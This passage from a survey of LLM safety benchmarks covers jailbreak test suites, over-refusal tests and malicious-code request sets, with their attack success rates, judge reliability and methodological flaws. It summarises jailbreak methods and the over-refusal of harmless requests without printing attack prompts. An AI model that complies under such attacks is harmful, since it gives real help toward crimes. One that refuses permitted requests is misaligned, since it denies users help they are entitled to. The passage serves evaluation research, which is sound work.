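The HarmBench team removed requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as for code that encrypts files, which is useful to both security developers and criminals. They also wanted a good share of the behaviours to ask for help that a search engine couldn't provide. One team member searched Google for answers to 20 behaviours from each of several sets, and found answers for half of those from AdvBench and none of HarmBench's contextual ones. The test was small and the team had an interest in the result, but the gap is large.

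*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses 313 questions that a person with internet access should be able to answer well within an hour. This makes replies easy to check, and publishing them spreads no new information. The drawback is that a successful attack on one of these questions gives the attacker little that an hour of searching would not.

Their choice was a reaction to four faults in earlier sets:

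- Repetition: 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for instructions for the same kind of weapon. Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 distinct behaviours in the whole set.
- Vagueness: some prompts are so badly worded that a judge can't tell what would count as an answer.
- Impossible questions: one set asks for a diagnosis without listing any symptoms, and another asks for classified information that no model should have.
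- Requests that models answer anyway: one set includes a question about a cannabis product that is legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answers it.

Prompts that a model would answer without an attack inflate every attack's score. Souly and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the major developers' models refused at the time. The questions cover six categories that five companies' policies all prohibit. Each category has at least 50 questions, and about 70% of all the questions are new.

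JailbreakBench sorts its harmful behaviours into ten categories from OpenAI's usage policies and pairs each behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for help running a fake charity with a question about businesses that have misused donations. This makes it possible to spot defences that work by refusing anything on a sensitive topic. Without added defences, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama 2 refused more than 60%, so some of Llama 2's resistance to attack came from refusing too much. Chao and colleagues describe the harmless requests as a quick check rather than a full test of usefulness.

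*WildTeaming at Scale* introduces WildJailbreak, a dataset based on tactics that real users tried in order to get past a model's refusals. The paper identifies 105,000 uses of such tactics in two public collections of conversations, groups them into about 5,700 distinct tactics, and uses these as models for new adversarial prompts. Most of the dataset is training data, with 262,000 prompts and replies of four kinds, namely plain harmful, plain harmless, adversarial harmful, and harmless prompts that look adversarial.

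The test portion has 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, all derived from HarmBench's standard behaviours. The researchers generated about 12,000 candidates and kept only prompts that succeeded against at least one of a group of weak models. Because of this filtering, success rates on this set will tend to be higher than the rate for a typical attempt.

| Suite | Released | Harmful items | Harmless items | Who supplies the attacks |
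|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | February 2024 | 510 behaviours | none | 18 methods, run by the authors |
| StrongREJECT | February 2024 | 313 questions | none | 37 methods, run by the authors |
| JailbreakBench | April 2024 | 100 behaviours | 100 | 4 methods at first, open to submissions |
| WildJailbreak (test set) | June 2024 | 2,000 adversarial prompts | 250 (210 in the paper's appendix) | already in the prompts |

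### What the attacks achieved

Mazeika and colleagues tested their 18 methods, one of which was to make the harmful request directly, on 33 models. No attack worked well on every model. They also report that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but they based this conclusion on the open models. Claude 2 complied less than 5% of the time under each of the seven text attacks they tried on it. They could not run white-box attacks on it because Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights.

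Larger models were no safer. GCG, the white-box attack that Zou and colleagues published with AdvBench, succeeded 33%, 30% and 38% of the time against the three sizes of Llama 2, from smallest to largest. Success rates differed much more between model families, which suggests that training matters more than size. Contextual requests were also harder to defend against. Without any attack, models complied with 46% of them on average, compared with 24% of standard requests. Mazeika and colleagues consider contextual requests the most useful to a criminal because a search engine can't answer them.

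They also trained an open model to resist GCG. GCG succeeded 6% of the time against this model, compared with 70% against a similar model without the training. An attack in which a second language model writes the prompts still succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 67% without the training. Reporting only the GCG result would have made the model look much safer than it was.

The first JailbreakBench results, from 2024, show how much depends on the attack:

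| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt from a public website | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| PAIR (a second model writes the prompts) | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Adaptive attack (tailored to the target) | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

GCG succeeded against Llama 2 7B on 3% of JailbreakBench's behaviours and 35% of HarmBench's standard behaviours. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower GCG figures mainly to harder behaviours and a stricter judge. The model replies in JailbreakBench were also shorter, at 150 tokens. The roughly tenfold difference between the two suites is a strong reason not to compare success rates across suites.

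Souly and colleagues tested 37 attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. They scored each reply from 0 to 1, with refusals at 0 and higher scores for more specific and convincing help. Most attacks did poorly, and only two averaged above 0.5 against GPT-4o. But an attacker who tried them all and kept the best reply to each question would average 0.95 to 0.99, depending on the model. These averages are probably a little too high, because taking the highest of 37 scores favors replies that the judge scored too generously. Even so, they show that someone who tries many attacks can easily break a model that resists most of them.

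WildJailbreak's main finding is that including all four kinds of its data in the training mixture reduced a model's compliance with adversarial test prompts from 60% to 1.7%. The model refused only 1.6% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks. When the researchers left the harmless examples out of training, compliance with the adversarial prompts fell to 0.2%, but the model refused 54% of the harmless prompts. The test prompts came from the same process as the training data, so the 1.7% figure overstates the method's effectiveness. On an older collection of handwritten attacks, compliance fell from 50% to 14%.

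These figures all describe models from 2023 and 2024. Developers publish few figures for newer models, so the best recent evidence comes from the 2026 tests by Galisai and colleagues. Anthropic's models gave unsafe replies to the tests' reworded prompts 17% of the time and OpenAI's about 42%, while the rate for several other companies' models was above 65%. The rate also varied with the style of rewording, from 37% to 65%. Modern models are still vulnerable, and attacks still reveal much larger differences between them than plain requests do. However, the prompts and judges differ from those of the four suites, so comparing the figures can't show whether models have improved since 2024.

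### What an attack success rate can show

An attack success rate is a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is. If testers try a set of attacks, then:

success rate of the best possible attack ≥ highest success rate among the attacks tried

A high attack success rate proves that a model is vulnerable, but a low rate may only mean that the tester lacked a good attack. In the JailbreakBench table, the first three attacks on Llama 2 each succeeded on at most 3% of behaviours, so a tester who had only those attacks might have called the model robust. The fourth attack succeeded on 90%.

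Chao and colleagues added a filter to GPT-4 that reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 78% to 10%. But they reused prompts that had worked without the filter and did not adjust them to get past it. They warn that such tests give only a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed, and that a fair test of a defence needs attacks designed for it.

The bound also depends on the judge, because counting useless replies as successes can inflate the measured rate. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack that an earlier paper had reported as 43% successful against GPT-4, and found the replies mostly vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that attacks which get past refusals often also make the model less competent.

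To test this, they ran the 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful questions anyway, so any drop in its scores had to come from the attack's effect on the quality of its answers. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. They found the same pattern when they applied the attacks to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. An attack can therefore make a model willing to help with a crime while lowering the quality of its help, and a judge that looks only for refusals will miss that drop in quality.

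Attacks also go out of date. The handwritten prompt that succeeded on 90% of behaviours against Vicuna failed every time against the GPT models, and Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was popular. A model may therefore score low on published prompts only because its developer has seen them.

The suites also leave some kinds of attack untested. JailbreakBench doesn't let attackers change the system prompt. All four suites score the reply to a single message. Models can rank differently when tested over several turns, because the attacker can respond to each reply.

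## Tests that pair harmful requests with harmless ones

A model that refuses every message gets a perfect score on any list of harmful requests. Paired benchmarks correct for this by adding harmless requests and reporting how often the model refuses them (the over-refusal rate) alongside the harmful-response rate.

The rate at which a model answers harmful requests and the rate at which it refuses harmless ones also show whether it can tell the two kinds apart. A model that refuses 70% of requests at random answers 30% of the harmful ones and refuses 70% of the harmless ones, so its two rates add up to 100%. The sum is the same at any other level of random refusal. A sum well below 100% means that the model is responding to some difference between the two kinds of request.

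The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones. If the harmless ones were all about cooking, a model could do well by refusing anything that mentions crime.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

*XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Others involve figures of speech, harmless targets (such as garden weeds), violence in video games, definitions, historical events, nonsensical discrimination, or the private details of public institutions and fictional characters.

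The team then turned the safe questions into 200 unsafe ones by changing as few words as possible, for instance by replacing the Python process with a person. The unsafe set is smaller because one unsafe question sometimes serves as the contrast for two safe ones.

Three of the researchers labelled the replies by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, and each reply received two labels. A partial refusal might object to "killing time" at an airport and then suggest ways to pass the time. The labellers agreed on at least 93.8% of each model's replies (kappa 0.89 or higher).

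| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

Llama 2 does better than GPT-4 on the unsafe questions, partly because it tends to refuse questions that contain alarming words, including safe ones. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games, often even after recognising that the setting was a game. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model learned to react to individual words rather than the meaning of the whole question. They suspect that words like "killing"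 appeared mostly in unsafe examples during safety training, but they could not check because Meta and Mistral don't publish their training data.

XSTest is better at finding faults than at ruling them out, because its questions are single English sentences and a model that answers all of them may still refuse longer or subtler requests. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have tested their models with it, according to Bocconi University, and recent models do well on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks it as saturated.

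### Generating borderline prompts by machine

Writing such questions by hand is slow, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the work:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few restrictions, writes 2,000 harmful requests for each of ten categories, and the researchers remove duplicates.
2. The same model rewrites each request as five new ones that sound risky but have a safe answer. It sees five good examples and an instruction to avoid fictional settings and words like "legal".
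3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro vote on whether each rewrite is safe.
4. If the majority votes against a rewrite, Mistral 7B answers it and the three models assess the answer. If they find the answer safe, the rewrite goes into the safe set after all.

This process produced 80,000 safe prompts. The researchers also released about 600 harmful prompts and OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a harder subset of about 1,000 safe prompts. At least three leading models had refused each prompt in this subset.

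The weak point is the filter, which let through 16% of the harmful prompts in a check on 100 prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of 1,000 unfiltered prompts are harmful, 864 safe prompts and 16 harmful ones would pass, making 1.8% of the final set harmful. They believe the true figure is lower because fewer than 10% start out harmful. But the published percentages fit a check with only 25 harmful prompts, four of which passed. The Wilson interval for four in 25 runs from 6% to 35%, which would put the harmful share of the final set between 0.7% and 3.9% under the same 10% assumption. The fourth step adds another risk, because a small model may give a harmless answer to a harmful request only when it doesn't know enough to give a harmful one.

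Mislabelled prompts matter most in the hard subset. Models are more likely to refuse a prompt that is harmful, so choosing prompts that several models refused will tend to raise the share of harmful prompts that the filter missed. This selection also makes the refusal rates much higher than users would experience, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families. On the hard subset, Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the safe prompts, Llama 3 70B refused 38%, Mistral Large 10% and GPT-4o 7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88%, even though it had helped to filter the prompts. Newer versions usually refused less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of safe prompts fell from 57% to 13% over three versions, but the latest version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Across all the models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89,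 where 1 would mean identical rankings. Cui and colleagues conclude that most models become safer by refusing more of everything.

Most of the defences against adversarial prompts tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B also increased refusals of safe prompts. A system prompt telling models to be both helpful and safe had the same effect, though its size varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on safe ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and only 10 on safe ones.

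### Scoring how much a reply helps

XSTest and OR-Bench both measure refusals. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, measures how much useful help a model gives to someone with a harmful aim. It covers weapons and explosives (180 prompts), political violence and terrorism (132), and criminal and financial activities (188). These categories come from US and international law.

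Experienced red teamers wrote the 500 public prompts in spring 2025 while testing attacks on then-current models, and a second expert reviewed each prompt. To avoid focusing on one company's models, the red teamers divided their effort roughly equally among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers. Each adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. For example, one prompt asks the model to restage a famous 1950 robbery with modern technology, and its counterpart asks for an account of the original robbery.

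Each adversarial prompt also has its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains specific, usable help. Three models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer every question, and the majority answer counts. The reply's harm score is the share of questions answered "yes".

Suppose an invented prompt disguises a request for help stealing a parked car, and the model describes a suitable tool and some of the steps. The three judges might vote like this:

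| Rubric question | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply name a tool that would open the car? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it give the steps in a workable order? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Does it explain how to start the car without a key? | no | yes | no | no |
| Does it explain how to avoid detection? | no | no | no | no |
| Does it suggest a way to sell the car? | yes | no | no | no |

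Two of the five answers are "yes", so the harm score is 40 out of 100. If the model scores 0 on a second prompt by refusing it and 50 on a third, where three of six answers are "yes", its average risk score over the three is (40 + 0 + 50) ÷ 3 = 30. Two of the three replies gave some help, so an average of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the replies were harmful. Every question in a rubric has the same weight, so naming a tool counts as much as explaining how to start the car.

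The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless counterparts that the tested model refuses, as judged by GPT-4o mini alone. Knight and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini was right 95% of the time, while the three-judge panel agreed with human labels on 89% of the harm questions.

The 26 tested models had a median risk score of 44.4 and a median over-refusal score of 3.2. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score, at 78.1, and refused only 0.6% of harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, at 14.1, but refused 21.8%. Knight and colleagues describe the two scores as inversely related, with exceptions. OpenAI's o1 did fairly well on both (21.7 for risk and 5.2 for over-refusal), while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored worse than average on both.

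An attacker can use more than one model. When Knight and colleagues took the most harmful reply any model gave to each prompt, the average risk score rose to 89.

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts to prevent contamination, shows that developers can improve a model's risk or over-refusal score without making the other much worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused far fewer harmless prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.5% against 21.1%) but had a much higher risk score (38.0 against 13.0). Claude 4 Opus, with extended reasoning, scored lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both risk (24.8) and over-refusal (1.9%). The best of the more recent models have risk scores between 8 and 10.

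FORTRESS leaves out offensive cyber operations because Knight and colleagues found it too hard to set an objective threshold of risk or to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. XSTest and OR-Bench have no category for code, but CyberSecEval measures the false refusal rate on cybersecurity questions.

### Refusal and harm in open models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used both rates to audit open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their paper gives the number of models as 21, but its main results list 22. The models include several generations of Llama and Qwen, along with models from Europe, the Middle East, India, Korea and Japan. Each received about 340,000 English prompts at temperature 0:

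| Prompt set | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (statements about social groups) | 125,672 | 125,279 |
| OR-Bench | 655 | 80,359 |
| BOLD (sentence openings from Wikipedia) | 0 | 7,201 |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 |

Two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, sorted the replies into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. The main results use Llama's labels. Both models were also among those tested.

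The results for five models show how widely the rates differed:

| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful responses, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0% |
| Teuken 7B (Europe) | 4.62% | 8.95% | 11.11% |
| Airavata 7B (India) | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.56% |

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful responses (r = −0.032) and concluded that a model's refusal rate is essentially no guide to its vulnerability. This appears to contradict Cui and colleagues' finding that safer models refuse more harmless prompts, but the near-zero figure depends heavily on one model, Airavata. In the published OR-Bench rates, the correlation is −0.02 across all 22 models and −0.38 without Airavata, so the other models tended to give somewhat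 fewer harmful replies if they refused more.

The two papers also scored replies to harmful prompts differently. Cui and colleagues counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as acceptance, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmless answers as safe. The hard subset also exaggerates differences in refusal. The evidence supports a real but loose trade-off, which Qwen 2.5 7B largely avoids despite its small size.

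Teuken refused more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, while Airavata did the opposite. This can happen because the suites test for different causes of refusal. XSTest uses alarming words in questions whose meaning is obvious, so it detects models that react to individual words. OR-Bench's prompts are closer to a harmful purpose, so it detects models that avoid whole subjects. A model can do one without the other, so a good result on one suite doesn't predict the result on the other.

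The gap between the suites may be larger than Al Hasan and Biswas report. All their XSTest rates are multiples of 1/450, so they may have divided by all 450 questions instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, Teuken refused 50 safe questions (20%) and Llama 3 8B refused 19 (7.6%).

The audit's other conclusions have weaker support. Al Hasan and Biswas say that refusal habits are stable within model families, but the over-refusal rate on ToxiGen rose from 6.6% for Llama 2 7B to 17.1% for Llama 3 8B, then fell to 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Their test for differences between the Llama and Qwen families was not significant at the usual 5% level.

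They also conclude that models protect people with disabilities less well than they protect racial and religious groups. Airavata's results fit this conclusion, with harmful replies to 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability and at most 5.7% for any other group. DeepSeek-R1 7B, however, had its lowest rate of harmful replies for mental disability, out of 13 groups. There is better evidence that models are oversensitive to mentions of some groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate.

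### Judges agree on refusals more than on harm

Al Hasan and Biswas then compared the labels of their two judges and found a kappa of 0.847. The over-refusal rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.990. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal rate on ToxiGen was 8.61% with the Llama judge and 8.71% with the Qwen judge.

For harmful responses, the correlation was only 0.356. The same model had a harmful-response rate of 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. The judges disagreed mostly about replies that gave indirect or partial help, or that began with a warning. Refusals are usually explicit, but deciding whether partial help is harmful requires a threshold, and the judges used different ones. Most of the models' harmful-response rates were also close to zero, so relabelling a few replies could change the models' ranking.

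This weakens the claim that over-refusal and harm are unrelated, since that claim relies on one judge's harm labels. The paper's human check doesn't show which judge was better. One of the researchers looked at 50 XSTest replies on which the judges disagreed, and reports agreeing with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. When two judges give different labels, a person can agree with at most one of them, so the counts should total no more than 50, not 88. Elsewhere, the paper reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to check.

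### Combining the two rates

Readers often want one number, and producing it means deciding how much a harmful reply matters compared with a needless refusal. Anyone who builds a combined index, as the company Artificial Analysis does, has to choose weights. A simple version is:

score = w × share of harmful requests refused + (1 − w) × share of harmless requests answered

Here w is the weight on harm, from 0 to 1. *XS Test*, an automated test from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), reports the share of all prompts that a model handles correctly. With this score, w equals the unsafe share of the prompts rather than a value someone chose. For the original XSTest, which has 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions, w would be 0.44.

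With that weight, and with partial refusals counted as mistakes, Llama 2 with its original system prompt would score 66.7% and Mistral 7B without a system prompt would score 65.1%. These scores are close even though Llama 2 refused or partly refused most of the safe questions, while Mistral answered most of the unsafe ones. Mistral would score higher than Llama 2 if w were below 0.43. If w were 0.8, Llama 2 would score 88% and Mistral 38%. GPT-4 would beat both at any weight from 0.09 to 0.96, so the choice of w matters much less for a model that does well on both kinds of question.

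Röttger and colleagues would give harm more weight than over-refusal. They argue that over-refusal makes a model less helpful but "does not obviously cause harm itself", so some of it is acceptable in return for a large gain in safety. They also say that refusing some harmless requests about stories may be worthwhile if it stops people from getting harmful help by presenting their requests as fiction. Scale AI's leaderboard goes further and ranks models by risk score alone, showing over-refusal in parentheses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first among the original models despite refusing about a fifth of harmless prompts.

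One argument for giving over-refusal more weight is that most people who ask about a sensitive subject have ordinary reasons, so even a low over-refusal rate can affect many more users than a high harmful-response rate. Cui and colleagues cite OpenAI's guidelines, under which models should assume good intentions and users are responsible for any later misuse of an answer. Under those guidelines, a model should answer a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods, even though a thief could use the answer. Knight and colleagues add that refusals can hinder people working to prevent the harms in question, and that broad refusals can create a false sense of security.

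Al Hasan and Biswas reject a single combined score because it hides whether a model's mistakes are answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. Their position is the strongest, since the right weight for each kind of mistake depends on the use. A chatbot for children and a tool for fraud investigators need different weights, and anyone with both error rates can apply their own.

Even two rates don't capture replies that fall between refusing and complying. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, tests whether a model can answer borderline health questions with safe, general guidance without usable harmful detail. Such a reply is better for most users than a refusal, but scoring it requires the kind of judgment about partial help on which the audit's two judges disagreed.

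## Requests for malicious code

General harmfulness suites contain few requests for malicious code, and several, including FORTRESS, have no category for it. AdvBench has more. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) used five language models to sort its 520 harmful behaviours into requests for a program and requests for information. The models found 130 requests for a program, of which 129 remained after a quality check, about a quarter of the set. In their review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) report that JailbreakBench has about 10 such requests among its 100 harmful behaviours. This count matches the size of the benchmark's malware and hacking category, so it may include a few requests for advice.

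The share of prompts that request malicious code is harder to determine for SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, because both sort their prompts by subject rather than by the type of output requested. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories, so its computer intrusion category makes up 2.3% of the set, though those prompts may not all ask for code. HarmBench has seven subject areas, including cybercrime, which can contain both requests to explain an attack and requests for the program that carries it out.

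A model that writes every malicious program users ask for could still look safe, because refusing everything else would give it a refusal rate of 75% on AdvBench and about 90% on JailbreakBench. Researchers have therefore built separate benchmarks for malicious code requests.

### CyberSecEval

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, published one of the earliest, as part of a safety project at Meta. Part of the suite tests whether models write insecure code for ordinary requests. The other part has 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack, which the team built in three steps:

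1. Security engineers wrote sentence fragments of three kinds: an opening that says who is asking, a frame for the request, and a reference to an attack technique.
2. The team combined the fragments into every possible sentence.
3. A Llama chat model with 70 billion parameters rewrote the sentences to make them more varied and complex.

The techniques come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods real attackers use. The suite has 100 prompts for each of ten ATT&CK categories, which cover the stages of an attack from scouting a target, through gaining higher privileges and moving between machines, to taking data out.

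A second language model judges the replies. It counts a reply as harmful if it is directly relevant to the request and helps significantly in carrying it out, through working code or guidance. Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families complied with 53% of the requests on average, and the models that were better at coding complied more often.

The team also measured the judge's errors. Of the replies that it called harmful, 94% really were (its precision), and it caught 84% of all the harmful ones (its recall). If those figures hold across the whole test, they allow a correction:

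true harmful-response rate = measured rate × precision ÷ recall = 53% × 0.94 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 59%

The wording of the prompts is a larger problem than the judge. Bhatt and colleagues say they test openly malicious requests because code is not malicious in itself. But in their published sample fragments, the user speaks as a researcher, security analyst or security tester, and some of the frames ask for a harmless demonstration. Helping such a user may be an appropriate response.

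Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, acknowledged that a reader could take many of the test prompts as either safe or unsafe. Their remedy was a second set of prompts, on topics such as cyberdefence, that may look malicious but show no harmful intent. It gives a false refusal rate:

false refusal rate = harmless prompts refused because the model mistook them for a given risk ÷ harmless prompts sent

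Bhatt and colleagues measured over-refusal, meaning how often models refuse harmless requests, on questions that resemble requests for help with cyberattacks. They found only a small trade-off between avoiding over-refusal and refusing harmful requests, since many of the models answered most of these borderline questions and still refused most of the attack requests. This result is more encouraging than the one Cui and colleagues got from OR-Bench, though the two teams tested different models on different subjects.

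CyberSecEval 2 also has 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a chat model run the code it writes. They fall into five categories, such as breaking out of the isolated environment where the code runs, and the tested models complied with between 13% and 47% of them. CyberSecEval 3, released in August 2024, added tests of social engineering and of attacks that a model carries out by itself. According to Young and Moody, it tested the Llama 3 models and their contemporaries, and the autonomous test was a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows machine. The autonomous test measures what a model can do, so its results are not comparable to refusal rates.

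### RMCBench

Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *RMCBench*, started from real malware instead of a catalogue of techniques. They searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for repositories about malware with at least 200 stars and found 392. GPT-3.5 summarised what each program does. Two of the researchers then removed irrelevant and duplicate summaries and rewrote the rest as 182 requests. They divided these by whether the wording gives the purpose away, and added three more kinds of prompt:

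- Level 1 (80 prompts) uses at least one word from a list of 83 malicious terms, such as the name of a type of malware.
- Level 2 (102 prompts) describes what the program should do and avoids those words.
- Level 3 (100 prompts) puts a Level 2 request inside a template that users had shared online for getting past refusals.
- Code completion (100 prompts) supplies malicious code with a piece missing and asks the model to fill the gap.
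- Code translation (91 prompts) supplies malicious code and asks for it in another programming language.

The 473 prompts cover 11 types of malicious code, including viruses, spyware, ransomware and phishing. The 11 tested models date from 2022 to 2024. Nine are open models with at most 13 billion parameters, because the team could not run larger ones. The table gives the refusal rates for seven models, with averages over all 11:

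| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Completion | Translation | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89% | 70% | 52% | 28% | 10% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 81% | 44% | 76% | 14% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 28% | 69% | 35% | 13% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 35% | 56% | 13% | 4% | 36% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 79% | 19% | 55% | 7% | 1% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 23% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 18% |
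| Tulu 2 13B | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Average of 11 | 61% | 28% | 36% | 15% | 7% | 28.71% |

Removing the malicious words cut the average refusal rate from 61% to 28%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models recognise the vocabulary of malware better than its function. This matches the XSTest results of Röttger and colleagues, in which models refused safe prompts that contained dangerous-sounding words. But a description without the malicious words often fits a legitimate program too. For example, a program that sends heavy traffic to a server can be used to attack someone else's server or to stress-test the user's own. RMCBench counts any program written for such a description as malicious, because the description came from malware, so some of the drop in refusals reflects ambiguous prompts. Mazeika and colleagues removed requests of this kind from HarmBench.

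The templates made five models refuse less often at Level 3 than at Level 2 and the other six refuse more often. The refusal rate fell most for GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which people had written most of the templates. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 28% to 69%. In the six models that refused more, a well-known template seems to have triggered refusals of requests that they would otherwise have answered.

Models refused least when the prompt contained the malicious code itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that following the code distracts a model from the code's purpose. They also report that longer prompts draw fewer refusals, but their figures do not show this. For both completion and translation, the percentages they give for the six length bands add up to 100, so they appear to be each band's share of all refusals rather than its refusal rate. A band with more prompts will have more refusals even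 if the refusal rate is the same.

Two other conclusions rest on few comparisons. Chen and colleagues say that larger models in a family resist malicious requests better, based on two pairs, Llama 2 13B against 7B and GPT-4 against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mazeika and colleagues found no such pattern under attack. Chen and colleagues also suggest that training a model on code may weaken its resistance, since CodeLlama 13B refused 31% of the prompts and Llama 2 13B refused 49%. Bhatt and colleagues saw the same tendency in 2023. But DeepSeek-Coder, the other coding model tested, had the second-highest refusal rate, so later safety training probably matters as much as training on code.

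GPT-4 labelled all 5,203 replies as refusals, harmful replies or unclear ones. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 269 replies by hand:

| Label given by people | GPT-4: refusal | GPT-4: harmful | GPT-4: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (60) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful (171) | 3 | 168 | 0 |
| Unclear (38) | 2 | 27 | 9 |

GPT-4 agreed with the human labelers on 237 of 269 replies (88%). The published accuracy of 96.2% is higher because it weights each label by how often GPT-4 used it instead of how often the human labelers did. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4 labeled a code fragment harmful when it was too incomplete to mean anything. This barely affects the refusal rates, since GPT-4 counted 65 refusals and the human labelers counted 60. It inflates the harmful-response rates more, since GPT-4 counted 195 harmful replies and the human labelers counted 171. Nobody ran the code,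 so a "harmful" reply is one that looks like a malicious program, whether or not it would work.

### MCGTest, CySecBench and MalwareBench

Five more sets followed between August 2024 and August 2025. The figures here on how they were built and how models performed on them come from Young and Moody's review, which collected them from the original papers.

MCGTest came out of work on watermarks, hidden marks that would let an investigator trace malicious code to the model that generated it. Ning and colleagues, whose team overlaps with RMCBench's, gathered 129 cases of malicious code that people had obtained from language models and 395 more from a study of 21,959 malicious GitHub repositories, then sorted and filtered them into 406 prompts. The source material is realistic, but the paper tests how well the watermark survives and mentions refusals only in passing. The models tested, CodeLlama,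 DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder 2, date from 2023 and 2024.

CySecBench is the largest of the sets, with 12,662 prompts in ten categories of attack. Language models produced all of them. One listed 657 terms related to attacks, another turned the terms into requests, and two more filtered and reworded the results, leaving about 19 prompts per term. At the start of 2025, Wahréus and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on a sample of the prompts, using one method of their own to disguise the requests. The attack success rate was 88.4% for Gemini, 65.4% for ChatGPT and 17.4% for Claude. The paper gives no refusal rate for the undisguised requests.

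MalwareBench compares how often models refuse malicious coding requests with and without jailbreaks. Li and colleagues wrote 320 requests by hand, covering six areas and 29 kinds of function, and applied 11 jailbreak methods to each, producing 3,520 adversarial prompts. They tested 29 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. On average, the models refused 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the adversarial versions. Li and colleagues also graded the completeness of each harmful reply on a four-level scale and compared their judge's labels with those of human experts.

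The 60.93% on MalwareBench's plain requests is almost the same as the 60.80% on RMCBench's Level 1, but this is more coincidence than confirmation because the two benchmarks use different prompts, judges and models.

### MOCHA and ASTRA: hiding the purpose

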